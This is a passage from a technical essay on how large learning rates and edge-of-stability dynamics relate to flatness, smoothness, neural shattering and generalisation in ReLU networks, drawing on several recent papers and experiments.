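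Ma and Ying show that at a stable minimum with learning rate η, the average squared gradient for each weight is at most 2/η. With N weights, the sum of eigenvalues is then at most 2N/η, which is a very loose limit for a network with a million weights. They obtain tighter limits by requiring higher powers of the distance from the minimum to stay bounded as well, a stronger kind of stability that also involves the batch size. The factor N disappears where SGD is noisy enough to hold the whole sum below 2/η, as in the result mentioned with the stability limit.

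The inequality also depends on ‖W₁‖, which rescaling can make arbitrarily large, and the inequality is then useless. Ma and Ying argue that this doesn't happen in training, because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000.

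They also measured weight-gradients and input-gradients directly, by training many copies of that network and of VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20, and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. Solutions with small weight-gradients also tended strongly to have small input-gradients, and larger learning rates and smaller batches reduced both. This is some of the better evidence that the link holds beyond shallow networks, but like geometric complexity, these gradients are measured only at the training points. Under an extra assumption about how quickly weight-gradients change nearby, Ma and Ying extend the bound to a small region around each training point. The region is too small to cover most new inputs unless the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

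### Noisy labels

All the functions discussed so far fit the training data exactly. When the labels are noisy, this is usually a bad idea, and Qiao and colleagues proved that at a fixed learning rate it also becomes impossible as the dataset grows.

They return to one input, and suppose that each label is the value of some true function plus random noise of size σ. Away from an exact fit the Hessian has a second part, in which each training error multiplies the second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. In a shallow ReLU network these second derivatives are tame. Each neuron is its output weight a times (wx + b), so the only non-zero entries are x and 1. This keeps the second part under control, and the result is

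∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + R√(2L)

where L is the training loss and R is the largest size of any input (or 1, if that is larger). At an exact fit L = 0 and the original theorem returns. Unlike the original, this one does not require training to have reached a minimum. It applies wherever the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most 2/η, including points that gradient descent merely passes through.

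At a fixed learning rate η, gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit to noise once there is enough data. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced on a fixed interval and their labels are pure noise. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so an exact fit needs slopes of about σn. The slope has to change by that much at most of the n points, so the changes total about σn², and the proof shows that this scaling holds with high probability. Every exact fit is therefore a very sharp minimum. Since the stability bound on the total does not grow with n, gradient descent can settle on an exact fit only if η shrinks like 1/n². Doubling the data cuts the highest such rate by a factor of about four, and adding neurons doesn't help.

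A function that can't bend much can't overfit much. Qiao and colleagues use this to bound the error, provided that the network fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its weights stay bounded, and the true function's total slope change is within the ceiling. The bound covers only the interior of the data, where g is not too small. For evenly distributed inputs, this can be the middle two thirds. The mean squared error there, measured against the true function, is at most of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for functions with a bounded total slope change. Networks in the lazy regime, whose weights barely move, can do no better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. Ten times the data cuts the error to about 16% of its former value at the first rate and about 22% at the second.

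The error bound shrinks as η grows, in proportion to η^(−2/5). But if η is so high that the true function bends more than the ceiling permits, no stable network can match it, and the conditions of the theorem fail. The error should therefore fall and then rise as η increases, so the largest usable rate is not necessarily the best one.

Qiao and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons with gradient descent on 30 points whose true function is a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0, with noise of size 0.5. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the network fit the noise. At η = 0.4, it learned a simple function with few knots. As the learning rate increased between these extremes, the error against the true function fell and then rose. The learning rate therefore acted much like an explicit smoothing parameter, although the loss didn't penalise roughness. Weight decay, which shrinks the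 weights slightly at every step, is known to limit the total slope change in a similar way.

At large learning rates, most of the knots had moved outside the range of the data. A neuron whose knot lies out there is either switched off for every training input or adds a straight line. This may be why a network with 100 neurons behaves as if it had a handful. No knot sat exactly on a training point at any learning rate down to 0.01, so the differentiability assumption held in these runs.

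The theory applies to any flat solution that meets the conditions, but it does not establish whether gradient descent will find one. The evidence that training reaches such a solution comes from the experiments.

### Logistic loss

Classifiers rarely use squared loss. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they usually use the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) found that the connection between flatness and smoothness only partly holds for this loss.

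The reason lies in the Hessian. Under squared loss every training point contributes ∇f∇fᵀ at full strength. Under logistic loss, its contribution carries the factor

e^(−f) / (1 + e^(−f))²

which is 0.25 when the output is 0, about 0.007 when it is 5 or −5, and about 0.00005 at 10 or −10. A network can therefore make its minimum flat simply by being confident. Qiao and Wang take n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, including random ones, and construct a network whose output is +γ or −γ at each point, always with the correct sign. Its sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). The factor e^(−γ) wins as γ grows, so the sharpness can be as small as we like while the function zigzags through pure noise. No learning rate is high enough to rule this out by stability alone.

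Gradient descent can end up in such a place. With ten points, coin-flip labels, 20 neurons and η = 1, the network fitted every label within 100,000 steps. The sharpness fell towards zero, with some ups and downs, rather than hovering around 2 as it would have if training had stayed at the edge of stability.

A smoothness bound still holds in the region where the network is unsure. Call a training point uncertain if the output there lies between −γ and γ. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, a flat network has to be smooth in the same weighted sense as before. The bound is looser by two factors, which are 1 divided by the share of points that are uncertain and 1 divided by the factor above evaluated at γ. The second is about 5 for γ = 1 and about 22 for γ = 3. A larger γ counts more points as uncertain, but the second factor grows exponentially with γ. If no training point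 is uncertain, the bound doesn't constrain the function.

Qiao and Wang close part of the gap by assuming that the network already generalises a little, meaning that its expected loss approaches the best possible loss as n grows, however slowly. The network's predictions must then be uncertain on roughly the same inputs as the true probabilities, and in that region flatness improves the slow rate to nearly the best achievable. The result therefore assumes some of the generalisation that one would like to prove.

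In practice, the bad solutions were harder to reach with more data. With 80, 160 or 400 points and random starting weights, the network did not become extremely confident. Larger learning rates again gave smoother functions, and the expected loss was again U-shaped in η. But when the network started from a confident fit of noisy labels, gradient descent slowly made it even more confident. With logistic loss, a network can lower its sharpness to 2/η by learning a smoother function or by becoming more confident, and the starting weights seem to influence which happens.

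### Deeper networks and other optimisers

The proof for shallow networks does not apply to Adam, because Adam's stability limit does not bound the ordinary sharpness. No comparable bound on how much the learned function bends is known for Adam.

For deep networks trained with SGD, there is a partial argument and some new measurements. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) study attributions, which are maps of how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. A common attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If this gradient changes direction sharply when the input changes slightly, the explanation is unreliable, so the function's curvature in input space matters in practice. They argue that a larger learning rate should lower this curvature. The argument assumes a constant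 learning rate, training that is close to convergence and linearly stable, and a particular ratio of signal sizes across the layers that does not fall as the learning rate rises. It also relies on upper bounds that link curvature in the weights to curvature in the input, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower value. I would treat the argument as motivation for the experiments more than as a theorem about deep networks.

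The measurements are more persuasive. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. They stopped each run at the same training loss, so that a larger rate could not look better merely by being further along. Then they searched for the small change to each image that turned the input gradient furthest from its original direction. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal:

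| Network | Learning rate | Sensitivity of the input gradient | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Moderate | 0.61 | 77% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Near the edge of stability | 0.10 | 83% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Moderate | 0.11 | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Near the edge of stability | 0.07 | 73% |

The scores vary a lot around these averages, especially for ResNet-50 at the moderate rate. A single large rate made the transformer's training unstable, so its final classifying layer used a tenth of the other layers' rate. In a three-layer network on MNIST, larger rates gave lower sensitivity from early in training, well before the near-convergence stage that the argument assumes. The assumption about signal sizes was checked in this same small network.

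Sensitivity is only a proxy for curvature. It measures changes in the slope's direction, regardless of steepness, so it can fall because the function bends less or because the slope is steeper and the same bend changes its direction less. Ma and Ying found gentler slopes at larger learning rates, which makes the second explanation less likely, but they measured other networks.

Larger learning rates made some parts of the transformer more stable, but they made its attention maps easier to disturb. These maps are built from attention weights, which set how much each image patch draws on the others, and the weights became more concentrated as the rate rose. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute both effects to softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. When they replaced softmax with an unnormalised alternative, larger rates made the attention maps more stable too, though the result depended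 heavily on the activation function.

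## How can a flat solution still fit isolated data points?

The theorems that link large learning rates to smooth functions constrain the function's bending least at the edge of the data, as in the four-point example. Data with one input have only two ends, but with many inputs most of the data can lie near an edge, and a network can then satisfy the stability limit while memorising individual points. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, call this neural shattering, where neurons fire on very few training points but have large weights.

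### One neuron for each point

At an exact fit, the Hessian is an average over the training points, so a neuron that fires on few of them adds little to it. Take a neuron a·ReLU(w·x − b) that fires on only one of n training points, and write z for the value of w·x − b there. At that point, the gradient of the output with respect to a, w and b has squared length

z² + a²(|x|² + 1)

This gradient is zero at every other training point, so averaging over all n points makes the curvature from the neuron's own weights only 1/n times this amount.

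The curvature formula doesn't include the length of w. Suppose the neuron outputs the required value y at its point with a = ±1 and z = |y|. If its crease is very close to the point, w has to be very long for z to reach |y|, but the curvature is the same as if w were short. The function can therefore rise as steeply as we like next to the point.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, used this to build a flat network that fits any labels. A hyperplane can slice any single point off a sphere and leave all the others on the far side. So they put n different training points on a sphere of radius 1 and gave each one its own neuron, which fires only there. If no label is larger than D in size, the sharpness of this network is at most

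1 + (D² + 2)/n

The 1 comes from the output constant, which affects every point.

A network can fit 100 evenly spaced points on a circle, each labeled 1 or −1 by a coin flip, with neurons that each fire on only one point. Each neuron needs a slope of about 1,000 and fires only in a sliver within 0.001 of the circle. The function is zero everywhere inside a radius of 0.999 and spikes to 1 or −1 at each training point. The sharpness is 1.03, so gradient descent can settle on this network at any learning rate up to 1.94. The function's slope changes add up to about 101,000, but the weighted total that the theorems limit is only 0.014. This is partly because the weight g contains the square of the fraction of points on which a neuron fires, here (1/100)² = 1/10,000.

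With one input and squared loss, exact fits to noise get sharper as the dataset grows, but on a sphere they can get flatter.

The construction depends on the neurons' biases, b. Without them, every crease would pass through the centre, and each neuron would fire on about half of an evenly covered sphere. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues point out that the generalisation gap then shrinks at a rate of roughly n^(−1/4).

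This doesn't prove that gradient descent would find such a network, but there is an informal reason to expect something like it. A neuron's gradient comes only from the points on which it fires. If its crease drifts outwards until it fires on only a handful of points, and the network already fits those well, the gradient is too small to move the crease back much.

### The cost in high dimensions

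Liang and colleagues worked out how much this weakens the guarantees when the training points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, 89% of the ball's volume lies in the outer fifth of its radius, compared with 20% in one dimension. The weight g becomes tiny in this region. A crease at distance t from the centre cuts off a share of the ball that shrinks like (1 − t)^((d+1)/2) as t approaches 1. The formula for g squares this share and multiplies it by the average distance from the crease, which gives

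g ≈ (1 − t)^(d+2)

up to constants. Halving the distance between the crease and the surface divides g by 8 with one input and by 4,096 with ten.

Flat solutions still provably generalise in the limit. As the number of training examples n grows, the generalisation gap of every flat solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. For the hardest data, the gap provably shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty, earlier work gives a rate of about n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions. The table shows how many times larger the dataset has to be to cut the gap tenfold at each rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

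| Inputs (d) | Flat solutions, at least | Flat solutions, at most | Weight decay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10¹² | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁵ | 10²² | 10⁴ |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴² | 10⁴ |

The upper and lower bounds on how much data flat solutions need are far apart, so the true amount in ten dimensions, for example, is very uncertain. But even the lower bound grows exponentially with the dimension. Above seven dimensions it exceeds the upper bound for weight decay, so in theory flatness is a weaker safeguard than small weights in those dimensions.

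The lower bound comes from a set of functions that are hard to learn but add little to the quantity the ceiling limits. In this construction, small caps that don't overlap cover the surface of the ball, each about ε wide and ε² deep. Each cap has one neuron that is active only inside it and reaches a height of 1. The sign of each neuron is arbitrary.

- To reach a height of 1 over a depth of ε², a neuron needs a slope of 1/ε². The weight g at that depth is about ε^(2d+4), so the neuron adds about ε^(2d+2) to the weighted total.
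- There is room for about ε^(−(d−1)) caps, so all of them together add about ε^(d+3).
- A cap contains a share of about ε^(d+1) of the data. Until n reaches about ε^(−(d+1)), many caps contain few points or none, and no method can tell whether their neurons point up or down.
- Wrong signs on a fixed fraction of the caps cost a squared error of about ε², which is n^(−2/(d+1)) at that sample size.

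With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, about a billion caps add only 10⁻¹³ to the weighted total, so practically any learning rate allows them. Learning their signs would take about 10¹¹ examples. Standard lower-bound proofs keep the test functions smooth by lowering their bumps, but this one keeps them at full height and moves them outwards, where the ceiling barely applies.

This is a worst case. It shows that flatness alone cannot guarantee anything better, which leaves open how often real problems resemble these functions.

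The same lower bound applies to the mean squared error when a flat network estimates a true function from noisy labels. Liang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on that error of n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), provided that the network fits each training label at least as well as the true function does. With one input, the lower bound is n^(−1/2) and the upper bound is n^(−4/11). The faster rate that Qiao and colleagues proved holds only for the interior of the data. Because of the two ends, ten times the data cuts the worst-case error over the whole range to no less than about 32% of its former value, compared with 16% in the interior.

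### Large-rate training on noisy data

To test whether training causes shattering in practice, Liang and colleagues drew 512 points from the ten-dimensional ball and labeled them with a linear function of slope 1 plus noise of variance 1. They trained a network of 2,048 neurons with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, capping very large gradients early on to keep training from diverging. The sharpness hovered around 2/0.9, or about 2.2, as expected at the edge of stability.

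Each neuron ended up firing on at most about 10% of the points, while its weights stayed large. The mean squared error was about 1.105, apparently measured against the noise-free function, since the paper reports the training loss separately. A network that fits every noisy label exactly would have an error of about 1, so this one had essentially memorised the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the neurons kept firing on much more of the data and the error was about 0.055.

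For comparison, a network that always outputs 0 would have an error of about 0.083 here, because a linear function with slope 1 varies little inside a ten-dimensional ball. The flat solution's error was about thirteen times that, and even the regularised network did only modestly better than always outputting 0. The problem is very noisy, which favours explicit penalties.

The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of the rate. Liang and colleagues isolated it in a separate set of runs with five inputs, where they varied the learning rate and kept the rate times the number of epochs fixed at 10,000. As the rate rose, a larger fraction of neurons fired on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew. In one series of experiments with five inputs, the larger rate gave a higher error than the smaller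 one.

They also varied the number of input variables, keeping the learning rate at 0.5 and using 512 training points. With one input, every neuron ended with its knot outside the data. Qiao and colleagues had seen something similar for most neurons at large learning rates. With six inputs, up to 65% of the neurons stayed active. As they added inputs, the training loss fell while the error against the true function rose.

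As the dataset grew, the error also fell more slowly than it did with weight decay. With five inputs, a learning rate of 0.2 and datasets of 32 to 512 points, the error shrank only like n^(−0.1), so ten times the data would remove about a fifth of it. With weight decay it shrank faster than n^(−0.5), so ten times the data would remove at least two thirds. These datasets are small, and a slope fitted over a sixteenfold range of sizes is only a rough guide to the long-run rate.

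### Which data allow shattering?

Real images have hundreds or thousands of input values, yet networks trained on them at large learning rates generalise well. This would be hard to explain if the results for the ball applied directly to images. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues argue that generalisation depends on how easily hyperplanes can divide the data into many small, separate groups, a property they call data shatterability.

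The analysis uses half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that a hyperplane through it can leave on one side. The centre of an evenly filled ball has depth one half, and a point on its surface has depth zero. If a neuron's crease passes through a point of depth 0.2, at least 20% of the data lie on each side of the crease, so the neuron fires on at least 20% of the data. This means g is not small, and the ceiling limits the neuron's weight.

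The proof divides the data at some depth. In the deep part, the stability limit is an ordinary limit on how much the function can bend. In the shallow part, the proof doesn't rely on smoothness and only measures how much of the data lies there. The bound on the generalisation gap is the sum of the contributions from the two parts, so it is tighter when more of the data is deep.

To show how much this matters, they analysed data that are spread evenly in all directions but differ in how close they lie to the surface of the ball. A parameter α controls this: a share ε^α of the points lies within ε of the surface. The lower bound becomes n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), which is the earlier one when α = 1. With five inputs it gives these values:

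| α | Share of points in the outer tenth of the radius | Data growth needed to cut the gap tenfold, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 215 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 25 |

As α approaches zero, all the points move onto the sphere, where the network with one neuron per point fits every point. In experiments with five inputs and α between 0.1 and 5, adding data reduced the error faster when α was larger.

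Data can also be hard to shatter because they occupy few dimensions. Suppose the points lie on 20 straight lines in a 500-dimensional space. A neuron's crease meets a line at a single point, so along each line the neuron acts as an ordinary knot, and g behaves much as it does with one input. For data spread evenly over several m-dimensional balls, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved an upper bound of about n^(−1/(2m+4)) on the gap. The total number of dimensions, d, affects only the constant. In experiments with 20 lines, the error fell with extra data at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions.

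The clearest comparison used 2,000 points in 50 dimensions, spread either over a sphere or along 20 lines. Both cases used the same network, starting weights, learning rate (0.4) and noise variance (1).

| | Sphere | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness during training | Around 5 (2/η) | Around 5 (2/η) |
| Share of the data on which neurons fire | Mostly under 10% | 10–40% for many neurons |
| Error against the true function | 1.02 | 0.07 |

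The network fitted the noisy labels exactly within 2,000 epochs when the data lay on the sphere, but had not done so after 10,000 epochs when the data lay on the lines. Sharpness could not have predicted this difference, since both runs stayed at the same edge of stability.

Real images seem to fall between these extremes. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues trained a network of 512 neurons on 30,000 MNIST digits, and another on 30,000 random Gaussian inputs of the same dimension, which lie close to a sphere. The labels for both came from the same fixed network, with added noise. The network trained on Gaussian inputs memorised the noise within a few hundred steps. On the digits, the error against the true function started to rise only after thousands of steps. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' 2017 finding that networks fit random inputs faster than real images with random labels.

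On the digits, the network's errors were larger at shallow points than at deep ones. A larger learning rate therefore constrains the function unevenly, and the function can be smooth where the data are dense but sharply local where they are sparse. The network on the circle is an extreme example, since it is flat inside and all its spikes are at the rim. We cannot tell from a low sharpness or a low weighted total which of these regions a new input will fall in.

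Even the smoothness at the centre is weaker in high dimensions. When data fill a ball evenly, the limit on how much the function can bend out to 0.8 of the radius is looser than at the centre by a factor of about 1/0.2^(d+2), where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 125 with one input and about 240 million with ten. Dense regions are rare when the data have no low-dimensional structure.

### Flat enough versus flattest

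Some results link flatness to better generalisation because they concern only the flattest exact fits, not every fit flat enough to be stable. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, no biases and Gaussian inputs, where the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. It measures flatness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For ReLU networks, it identifies a class of exact fits that generalise badly because their input weights point away from the relevant directions. Even when their weights are rescaled to make them as flat as possible, these fits are sharper than the flattest fit by a factor of at least about √n for n examples, or about 100 for 10,000.

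If the label noise is low and the network can represent the true function well, any exact fit within a constant factor of the flattest generalises. This is consistent with neural shattering, because the stability limit stops the largest eigenvalue from settling above 2/η but doesn't push training towards the lowest possible sum of eigenvalues. The ten-input simulation was also far from the low-noise case, since the noise had about twelve times the variance of the true function. Vardhan and colleagues sketch an extension to networks with biases, which matters here because a neuron needs a bias to isolate a point.

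In an earlier counterexample, some of the flattest solutions to a classification problem generalise badly. The inputs are the corners of a cube, with every coordinate equal to 1 or −1. All the corners lie on one sphere, so a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest, and the data are highly shatterable.

### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability?

The results on shattering describe which solutions are stable. A branching experiment by Kwag and colleagues shows how the learning rate shifts training between typical and unusual images along the way. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons to tell cars from trucks, using squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01, which limited its sharpness to 200. At the edge of stability, they halved the learning rate in one copy of the run, raising its limit to 400. They compared the two copies at equal values of the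 learning rate times the number of steps, to account for the slower copy's shorter steps.

The difference between the copies depended on the group of images:

| Group (50 images each) | How Kwag and colleagues chose them | Alignment with the sharpest direction | Effect of keeping the larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | Typical images, pushed away from the other class | 0.68 | Faster learning |
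| Mislabelled | Typical images with the label switched | 0.47 | Faster learning |
| Boundary | Images whose 50 nearest neighbours are split between the classes | 0.09 | Slower learning |
| Typical | Images closest to the average of their class | 0.02 | Slower learning |

Alignment here is the squared cosine between the group's loss gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. It ranges from 0 to 1 and was measured shortly after the run reached the edge.

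The explanation uses self-stabilisation, in which bouncing at the edge pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Write S for the sharpness and ℓ for the average loss of one group. On top of ordinary descent, the push changes ℓ at a rate proportional to

−∇ℓ·∇S

A group benefits if the weight changes that lower the sharpness also lower the group's loss. If they raise its loss, the group learns more slowly than it would have at the lower learning rate. A general slowdown could not produce this pattern, because it would slow all four groups.

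Computing ∇S takes a lot of work, so Kwag and colleagues mostly tracked a simpler quantity:

(∇ℓ·v)² = |∇ℓ|² × alignment

where v is the sharpest direction. When they did compute ∇S, the two measures picked out the same leading group at 77% of the checkpoints, against 25% by chance.

The product shows that a group benefits only if its gradient aligns with the sharpest direction and stays large as training goes on. Alignment explains why the distant images lost most of their advantage when Kwag and colleagues pushed each one in its own random direction. Their gradients then largely cancelled along v, and the product fell by a factor of about ten. To benefit, the images therefore had to differ from their class in the same way, as well as being far from it.

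To test whether the effect persisted, they switched from squared loss to cross-entropy, under which a confident correct prediction has almost no gradient. The distant images stayed aligned with v, but the network soon classified them confidently, so the product of their alignment and gradient fell by orders of magnitude. The network kept getting the mislabelled images wrong, so their gradients stayed large, and they became the only group to benefit from the larger learning rate. Qiao and Wang found that the same fading of gradients lets a network become flat under logistic loss.

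The groups are artificial, and some of the pushed images have pixel values impossible in a real photograph. But the alignment pattern also appeared in the ordinary training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with v was −0.11 before the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge.

Which group benefits most depends on the data and the network. For cats and dogs, the boundary images gained the most, and they were further from their class averages than the distant group. When Kwag and colleagues moved the distant group further out, it gained the most again. In a ResNet, the mislabelled images gained the most. The pattern also held for momentum and for SGD with batches of 128, but the researchers did not test Adam.

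On small ImageNet images with two or three classes, the distant images still benefited from the larger learning rate, while the other groups did better after the rate was cut. With five or ten classes, every group did better after the cut. With that many classes, there are several sharp directions, and no single group dominates the sharpest one. With ten classes, the mislabelled images accounted for about 25% of the gradient's length but only 3% of the alignment. A single sharp direction may therefore explain little about large classifiers or language models, which choose among thousands of outputs.

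Kwag and colleagues also looked for shattered neurons directly, in a network of 50 neurons trained on 208 points in two dimensions. They moved eight of the points away from their class in a shared direction. Two neurons came to fire on 88% and 75% of these points but on at most 1.5% of the others, with weights about twice the typical size. The network fitted the eight points almost exactly before the sharpness reached its limit, and one of the two neurons was already selective at the start of training, so the edge of stability did not create these neurons. Once training reached the edge of stability, the loss on the eight points varied over three orders of magnitude, while the loss on the rest varied by a factor of about two.

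## Can a function be smoother and easier to bend at the same time?

Smoothness describes how the function responds to changes in the input, and stiffness describes how it responds to changes in the weights, so a function can be smooth without being stiff. In the two-neuron network from the start, the plain and split settings compute the same straight line, but the cosine between the two examples' gradients is 0.95 in one and 0.22 in the other. A larger learning rate could therefore give a smoother function and more local updates in the same run. We can check whether it tends to do both by looking at the tangent kernel, because the stability limit applies to it directly.

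### The stability limit applies to the tangent kernel

Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the output's weight-gradients ∇f(x₁), …, ∇f(xₙ). At an exact fit with squared loss, the Hessian is ΦΦᵀ/n, and the tangent kernel K is ΦᵀΦ. If u is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, multiplying both sides of ΦᵀΦu = μu by Φ gives

ΦΦᵀ(Φu) = μ(Φu)

So Φu is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue μ/n, and every non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian arises in this way. Mulayoff and colleagues use this in their proof to write the sharpness as the largest value of

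(1/n) |u₁∇f(x₁) + … + uₙ∇f(xₙ)|²

over all lists u of length one. This value is large when many examples have long gradients that point the same way. The 2/η limit therefore restricts how strongly the examples' gradients can add up.

In the plain setting, the kernel entries are 4 and 10 for the two points and 6 for the pair. The largest eigenvalue is 13.7, and half of that is the sharpness of 6.9 given earlier. In the split setting, the entries are 3.25, 6.25 and 1, and the sharpness is 3.3. If the split gradients kept their lengths but had the plain setting's cosine of 0.95, the sharpness would be 4.6. Shorter gradients account for about 2.2 of the 3.6 drop in sharpness, and weaker alignment for about 1.4.

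At η = 0.4 the sharpness limit is 5, which rules out the plain setting and allows the split one. But the network doesn't have to split. The setting 0.8·ReLU(1.25x − 1.2) + 0.96 also fits both points with a straight line. Its sharpness is 3.8, so it is stable at the same learning rate, but its cosine is 0.81, so it is still stiff.

### Patches of examples that move together

Fort and colleagues describe the critical length ξ as the size of the patches of data that move together under a gradient step. Suppose that a fraction p of the n training examples forms such a patch. Their weight-gradients are identical, with squared length k, and perpendicular to everyone else's. The kernel then contains a block of np × np entries that all equal k. The block's eigenvalue is npk, so it contributes kp to the Hessian's eigenvalues. At a stable minimum kp is at most 2/η, which gives

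p ≤ 2/(ηk)

With k = 100, a patch can hold at most 20% of the data at η = 0.1 and 5% at η = 0.4. If a network at the first limit has to meet the second, it has several options:

| Change | k | p | Curvature (kp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stable at η = 0.1 only) | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Smaller patches | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Shorter gradients | 25 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Some of each | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |

With smaller patches, an update helps fewer other examples, which would lower ξ. Shorter weight-gradients often mean a smoother function, because their length bounds how steep the function can be at the training points. The last row combines smaller patches with shorter gradients, so the two findings could result from the same limit.

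The gradients in a patch don't have to be identical. If every pair has cosine similarity c, the patch contributes roughly kpc, so lowering c from 1 to 0.25 has about the same effect as cutting the patch to a quarter of its size.

This argument is only an illustration, and it doesn't determine which option a network takes. Fort and colleagues mention a link between stiffness and the Hessian, but they don't use it to explain their learning-rate result.

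The closest published work is the analysis by Kwag and colleagues of which images dominate the sharpest direction. They compare two groups of m examples in which every gradient has length a. In one group the gradients all point the same way, and in the other they point randomly in d dimensions. For the random group, the expected squared projection of the average gradient onto any given direction is a²/(md). With 50 examples and 20 dimensions, that is a thousandth of the a² that a perfectly aligned group could reach.

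Nearly identical gradients occurred in a small two-dimensional experiment by Kwag and colleagues, where the cosines between the gradients of the eight displaced points approached 1 within the neurons that fired on those points. When they instead moved each point the same distance in its own random direction, the cosines stayed around 0.2 to 0.5.

Their car and truck experiment also shows the limit acting on the group whose gradients add up most. The distant images were almost perfectly aligned with the sharpest direction when the run reached the edge of stability. In the run that stayed at the edge, their alignment then declined and the sharpest direction turned towards the boundary images. In the copy with half the learning rate, the alignment stayed high until the sharpness reached its new limit. We would expect this from the patch argument, but Kwag and colleagues did not measure whether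 the distant images' gradients became less aligned with one another, and the network may simply have learned those images.

### Does the argument fit the stiffness experiments?

The patch argument assumes full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and an exact fit. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers with Adam in batches of 32 and measured stiffness before training finished. Some of these differences strengthen the argument and others weaken it.

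Small batches strengthen it. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, use a stability condition that includes the variation in curvature between examples. Along the patch's shared direction, the curvature is k for examples in the patch and 0 for the others. With batches of B examples from a large dataset, the condition becomes

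p + (1 − p)/B ≤ 2/(ηk)

With k = 100, switching from full batches to batches of 32 shrinks the largest allowed patch from 20% to 17% of the data at η = 0.1, and from 5% to 2% at η = 0.4. For a patch of one example, the condition limits k to about 2B/η. At η = 0.4, that is 160 with batches of 32 and 5,000 with full batches of 1,000 examples. Small batches therefore put tighter limits on the isolated, heavily weighted neurons of neural shattering.

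The Hessian's eigenvalues equal the kernel's only at an exact fit, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that a similar limit still applies early in training. When they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the sharpness peaked at 26 with η = 0.1 and at 211 with η = 0.01, a little above the 2/η values of 20 and 200. The network reached these peaks at around 60% training accuracy.

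They also measured how much the loss gradients vary around their average. The variance in the most variable direction peaked at 0.68 for the larger rate and 3.30 for the smaller one. Either shorter gradients or smaller patches could explain this difference. But the ratio of the smallest non-zero variance to the largest was higher at the larger rate (0.37, compared with 0.24), and it would have been the same if every gradient had shrunk by the same factor. A higher ratio means that the gradients vary more evenly across directions, as they would with smaller patches. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the same trend in a ResNet, in BERT and in a DenseNet (a convolutional network with many shortcut connections) trained on ImageNet. This evidence is indirect, because they used batch gradients, which average over many examples, and recorded only the most extreme values in each run. We therefore can't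 tell from the ratio what happened to pairs of images from the same class.

The argument is weaker for classification, because the limit has little effect on patches once a network is confident. Under logistic loss, confident examples add little to the Hessian, as Qiao and Wang showed. A patch with k = 100 has an effective k of 25 when its outputs are 0, and 0.7 when they are 5. At η = 0.4, a patch of uncertain examples can hold at most 20% of the data, while a patch of confident ones can hold all of it.

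On the other hand, logistic loss makes stiffness easier to connect to the kernel. The loss always pushes the output towards the label, so two examples of the same class have errors of the same sign. The cosine between their loss gradients is then the same as the cosine between their output gradients:

K(x, x′) / √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′))

With two classes, ξ is therefore a property of the kernel, but this is only roughly true for the ten classes used in most of the stiffness experiments.

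The most serious problem is that Adam can satisfy its own stability limit by changing how it rescales each weight's step, without changing the cosines that Fort and colleagues measured. The revised stiffness result agrees in direction with the patch argument but cannot confirm it.

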